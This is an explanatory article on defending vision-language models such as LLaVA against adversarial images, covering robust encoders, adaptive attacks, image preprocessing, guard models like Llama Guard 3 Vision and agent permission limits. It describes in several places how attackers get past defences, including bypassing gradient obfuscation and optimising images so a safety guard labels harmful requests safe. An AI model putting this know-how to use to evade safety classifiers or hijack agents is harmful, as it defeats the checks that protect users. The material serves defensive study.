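In current tests, the strongest defence is a vision encoder trained on adversarial images from start to finish. It lets LLaVA keep a little under half of its captioning score under a strong white-box attack at 8/255, compared with about 1% for ordinary LLaVA. Processing the image before it reaches the model takes less compute and often stops attackers who don't expect it, but there is little evidence that it works against those who do. Limits on what an agent may do still work when the model misinterprets the image.

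### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues described adversarial training as a min-max problem, in which the defender adjusts the model's weights to minimise the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing the pixels. The attack, usually PGD, has to run again for each update because images that fooled the model before an update may not fool it afterwards. With three gradient steps per attack, an update takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary one.

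The earlier "cat" or "dog" classifier had weights of ±0.001 on 150,528 pixel values, so an attacker with a budget of ε = 4/255 could raise a cat's score from −1 to 1.36. The largest possible rise is ε × Σᵢ |wᵢ|, so adversarial training favours weights with a smaller total size. If the new classifier uses only 10,000 of the pixel values, with weights of ±0.005, and still gives the photograph a score of −1, the same attacker can add only 4/255 × 50 ≈ 0.78, and the label stays "cat". But the classifier now ignores about 140,000 pixel values that each carried a little information, so it may do worse on ordinary photographs.

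Developers can train LLaVA on adversarial images when the encoder learns to match images with captions, when the whole model learns to answer questions, or at both stages. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) does both.

### Robust encoders that fit an existing LLaVA

A new encoder normally means retraining the rest of LLaVA, because the projector and language model have learned to use CLIP's particular features. Schlarmann and colleagues avoided this with a method called FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings). They trained a copy of CLIP to minimise

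max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z with |zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here x is an ordinary image, z an altered version of it, φ₀ the original CLIP and φ the copy. If the original represents a dog as (3, 1) and an attack moves the copy's output to (0, 2), the loss is 3² + 1² = 10, and training moves the output back towards (3, 1). Since z can also be the unaltered image, training also keeps the copy's features on ordinary images close to the original's, so the copy can replace CLIP in a finished LLaVA without further training.

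FARE needs images but no labels or captions. Its training, two passes through ImageNet, took about 0.2% of the computing used to train CLIP. An older method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to name the ImageNet class of each altered photograph, which distorted its features for other subjects. TeCoA's loss also depended only on the direction of a feature vector, so the vector's length could change during training, which matters because LLaVA's projector uses both. On ordinary images from four captioning and question-answering collections, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 76.2 with the original CLIP, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA.

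When images were changed by up to 4/255, FARE raised LLaVA's average score from 1.0 to 26.3. A version trained against changes of up to 2/255 scored higher on ordinary images (71.1) but lower under attack (20.1). FARE did better against targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using 25 images for each. At 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with CLIP and none with FARE.

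*Sim-CLIP* (2024) also retrains CLIP without labels and keeps its features close to the original ones. Its "Siamese" method trains one encoder to produce similar features for two versions of an image. Sim-CLIP also cut the success rate of targeted attacks at 4/255 from 100% to 0%, and its captioning scores at 8/255 were up to 7.6 points higher than those of earlier robust encoders.

### An encoder trained against attacks from the start

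FARE and Sim-CLIP have to stay close to features that CLIP learned without any attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan removed that restriction. They used AdvXLCLIP-L, an existing encoder of the same size as LLaVA's CLIP that had adversarial training throughout its pretraining on image-text pairs from the web. Its features differ from CLIP's, so they trained a new LLaVA-1.5 around it in the usual two stages. For a second version, they added adversarial instruction tuning, which means they also attacked the images during the second stage.

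They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches that of human-written captions. It compares runs of one to four words and gives more weight to runs that are rare in the collection, so "giraffe" counts for far more than "a". The score can exceed 100 because it is not a percentage.

The table gives average CIDEr scores on two captioning datasets and average accuracy on four question-answering datasets. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. It tried several reference captions or answers, set aside the images where the model failed, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision.

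| Vision encoder in LLaVA | Captions, ordinary images | Captions, under attack | Questions, ordinary images | Questions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

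Most of the improvement came from the encoder. Adversarial instruction tuning added 1.9 points on captions and 4.3 percentage points on questions, but lowered the scores on ordinary images. That loss may be larger than reported, because the separate scores for the two captioning collections, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8, not the 92.1 given in the table.

In one example, the ordinary LLaVA described an altered photograph of a baseball player as a man in a wheelchair with luggage. With FARE, it described a woman walking away from motorcycles. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it still described a baseball player preparing to hit the ball.

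Better robustness does not always reduce accuracy in captioning ordinary images. Without adversarial instruction tuning, a larger encoder from the same family, AdvXLCLIP-H, averaged 100.0 on ordinary images, almost the same as CLIP, and 44.2 under attack. Accuracy at reading words in images fell more. On TextVQA, which tests this skill, the model with adversarial instruction tuning answered 36.3% of questions correctly without an attack and 18.4% with one, compared with 42.9% and 0% for CLIP.

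Scores under attack are upper limits on robustness, because a better attack can lower them. FARE scored 39.0 on captions against a simpler attack with the same budget, three times its score against the stronger attack in the table. Later attacks may also lower the score of 43.5.

The robust encoders performed poorly on some ordinary image changes. Captioning scores fell by 14% with CLIP, 61% with AdvXLCLIP-L and 84% with FARE between the lightest and heaviest simulated fog. A self-driving car or a security camera might encounter fog far more often than an attack.

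Malik and colleagues also tested perturbations much larger than those used in the encoders' training, and counted toxic answers to about 1,200 prompts with adversarial images. At 16/255, there were 573 toxic answers with CLIP, 274 with FARE, and 196 with AdvXLCLIP-L and adversarial instruction tuning. At 128/255, the counts were 541, 626 and 261, so FARE no longer helped, while the AdvXLCLIP-L model still cut the number by about half.

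### Why adversarial training failed with the original CLIP

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial instruction tuning on a LLaVA with the original CLIP. The captioning score on ordinary images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the strongest attack, both remained at about zero. Malik and colleagues note that *Double Visual Defense* also found this kind of training fails on the original CLIP.

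The encoder's weights stayed fixed in this test, so an attack could still distort its features severely. A photograph of a dog might reach the projector with the features of a bus, while the training data called for an answer about a dog. The projector and language model can't recover the dog if the features barely represent it. Training on many such examples may teach the language model to rely less on the image, which would explain the poorer answers about ordinary pictures. Malik and colleagues conclude that the visual features have to be made robust first.

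Training the AdvXLCLIP-L encoder further during adversarial instruction tuning lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

A developer can't fix CLIP by placing a robust encoder beside it, either. In a test with a simpler attack at 8/255, a LLaVA with one robust encoder averaged about 43 on two captioning collections and TextVQA. Adding CLIP lowered the average to 8, close to the score with CLIP alone, because the attacker only had to fool the weaker encoder.

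### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

A defence can hide the gradient from an attacker without removing the weakness, as Chameleon's discrete tokens do. Rounding pixel values coarsely before LLaVA reads the image would have the same effect. PGD would make no progress and the model would look robust, but an attacker could leave out the rounding when calculating the gradient and put it back when testing the result.

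Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this problem "obfuscated gradients" in 2018. Bailey and colleagues explain that defences with this problem may pass their developers' tests and then fail against a new attack under the same conditions.

Random processing hides the gradient in another way, because the gradient changes from one run to the next. The attacker can average it over many runs. If t is one random version of the processing, an untargeted attack then becomes

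maximise the average over t of L(t(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Like leaving out the rounding, it is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence it faces.

Publishing a defence makes it easier to attack. Anyone can download the FARE encoder, put it into LLaVA and compute gradients through the defended model, as with the original. The tests of FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L attacked the defended models themselves, which makes their results more trustworthy than results from attacks that ignored the defence. A company can keep its image processing secret, but this protects only its own service. People who run LLaVA on their own computers can leave the processing out.

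### Random noise

Random noise can disrupt the precise pattern that an adversarial image depends on. Malik and colleagues added noise to images before a LLaVA with standard CLIP processed them. Scores under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, while scores on ordinary images barely changed.

Without noise, CLIP's features for an adversarial image had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those for the original. Adding noise raised the similarity to 0.71, so it moved the features part of the way back toward those of the original. With the robust model, the similarity was already about 0.95, so there was little for noise to correct.

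The noise defence still worked when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over it. But Malik and colleagues say it does not hold against a fully white-box adaptive attacker. They recommend it only as a practical defence against attackers who do not know how the software processes the image.

Noise was less useful against some of the hijacks on the LLaMA-2 variant of LLaVA. Bailey and colleagues tested images that made the model output a fixed sentence, and those with larger pixel changes survived more noise. Patches that worked wherever they were placed in the image survived high levels of both noise and JPEG compression, perhaps because they contained recognisable words and objects. The researchers had not optimised the images to survive either defence, so these were not adaptive attacks.

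### JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, which may include much of an adversarial pattern. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) tested compression against images optimised to give a model's answers a positive, negative or neutral tone. It reduced the attack's success to about the level of ordinary images. An adaptive attack that included the processing in its optimisation did better against every defence in the study, but it added visible patches to the picture. The study leaves open whether an attacker can get past the defence without the viewer noticing.

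Some adversarial images still work after compression. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) optimised a single pattern that can be added to many pictures. After light compression, the pattern still disrupted captions by Qwen2.5-VL in 94.2% of cases. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) found that JPEG compression, random resizing and small rotations all weakened its attack, but none stopped it completely.

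*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested image processing as a defense for web agents, applying it to every product picture on a page. The attack still succeeded more than 75% of the time after JPEG compression, blurring or moderate noise. Stronger noise cut its success to 45.7%, but the agent's accuracy without an attack fell to 58.5%, compared with at least 89.3% under the milder methods.

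### Redrawing the image

DiffPure adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it. The generator has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it should redraw the picture without the adversarial pattern. The 2023 experiments that made MiniGPT-4 produce toxic text also tested DiffPure, using Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. Adversarial images had raised the share of toxic continuations to between 54% and 67%. With a medium amount of noise, DiffPure lowered the share to between 33% and 38%, about the same as the 34.8% for a harmless picture. For the images with the smallest adversarial changes, using less or more noise left the share at 48% to 50%.

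Those images were not optimised against DiffPure, but *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* included an adaptive attack on it. DiffPure blocked the ordinary attack about as well as JPEG did, but the adaptive attack with visible patches again succeeded more often.

### Asking the question in several ways

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) leaves the image unchanged and changes the question. A language model writes five versions of the user's question and splits each into three simpler ones. If the user asks whether a picture shows jeans or a T-shirt, for example, the simpler questions might ask where the clothing is and what type it is. The vision-language model answers all 15 simpler questions, the language model combines the three answers for each version into one, and a majority vote decides the final answer.

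Against adversarial perturbations of 2/255, PDA raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about photographs from 45% to 75%. In the same test, JPEG compression alone reached 68%, and combining it with PDA reached 77%. On another task with the 13-billion-parameter model, PDA increased the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds.

Xu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks that averaged the gradient over PDA's rewritten questions, and accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%. But the attacks may have been too weak to test the defence properly, because LLaVA without PDA still answered 45% of the questions correctly under attack at 2/255. The attack by Schlarmann and colleagues reduced accuracy to 2.9% on questions from the same collection, though the two studies used different samples and settings.

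Rewording the question should help when an image was optimised for one wording, but much less when the changes to the image alter what the model recognises in it. In the 2026 tests on Qwen3-VL, which used image changes of up to 8/255, the model's answers to three separate questions all matched the false object in 64% of cases. A majority vote over those answers would repeat the error.

A warning in the prompt helps even less. Malik and colleagues told models either that the image might be adversarial or that it definitely was. With standard CLIP, these warnings helped only marginally under their strongest attack.

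### A second model as a guard

A company can also have another model check requests and answers. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard that Meta built from Llama 3.2 Vision. The guard labels a user's request or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe, according to 13 categories of harm. Its weights are public too, so the researchers attacked it with PGD, using 100 harmful conversations that included an image.

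| Largest change per pixel value | Harmful requests labelled safe | Harmful answers labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| No limit | 82% | 27% |

The guard did much better when it checked the answer. An attacker can alter the image in the request, but the guard seems to rely mainly on the text of the answer, which contains the harmful content. The test was also harsher than a real attack, because the researchers knew the harmful answer when they optimised the image. A real attacker would need one image that both overrides the chatbot's refusals and gets past the guard.

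Chi and colleagues recommend checking both requests and answers, and adding a guard that reads only text. Such a guard has no image input to attack, though text can still fool it. Neither kind of guard would catch every harm. For example, if an altered photograph makes a shopping agent report that a white mug is blue, the answer contains nothing unsafe.

### Certified guarantees

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the result, so it does not depend on which attacks researchers have tried. The main method for large networks is randomized smoothing. The software adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, no change with a total size below

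R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and the total size is the ℓ₂ distance between the two images. In practice, the software estimates a cautious lower limit for p from a large sample of noisy copies.

For example, even with very heavy noise (σ = 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and p = 0.99, R is only about 1.16. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by 8/255 has a total size of about 12.2. If the attacker changes every value equally, the guarantee covers only about 0.76/255 per value. It also guarantees only that the label stays the same, so a wrong label can be certified too.

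Free-form text creates another problem, because the vote needs a fixed list of answers. "A dog on a beach" and "a dog by the sea" mean nearly the same thing but would count as different answers. A company could certify the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a dog?", but a descriptive paragraph has no natural list of alternatives. Xu and colleagues note that most extensions of smoothing to vision-language models still deal with classification. Anyone trying to get around a model's refusals can also make changes larger than the certificate covers.

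### Limits outside the model

Companies can also plan for the model to misread some images and limit the consequences. Chi and colleagues advise limiting image access in safety-critical applications. A company could go further by removing some of an agent's permissions after it reads an image from an unknown source.

If an agent can browse the web and send messages, its software could require the user's approval for any message once the agent has opened a stranger's picture, and show the recipient and full text. A hijack like the one in the context-leak test could still make the model write the command to send a message, but the software would not send it without approval. This works however the attacker made the image, as long as ordinary software enforces the rule and the model cannot change it. But users may approve messages without reading them, especially if the agent asks often.

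The approval screen should show the original photograph, the price and the product details from the shop's records, rather than rely on the model's own description. If the model misidentified a white mug as blue, the user would see a request to approve "a blue mug".

Other measures stop only some attacks. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* tests a defence that randomly relabels the products on a page each time. This should hinder an image optimised to make the agent choose a particular label, such as "item 3", but not one that makes the product itself look like something else. Tools that search a web page for planted instructions can also miss an altered photograph, because it may contain no text.
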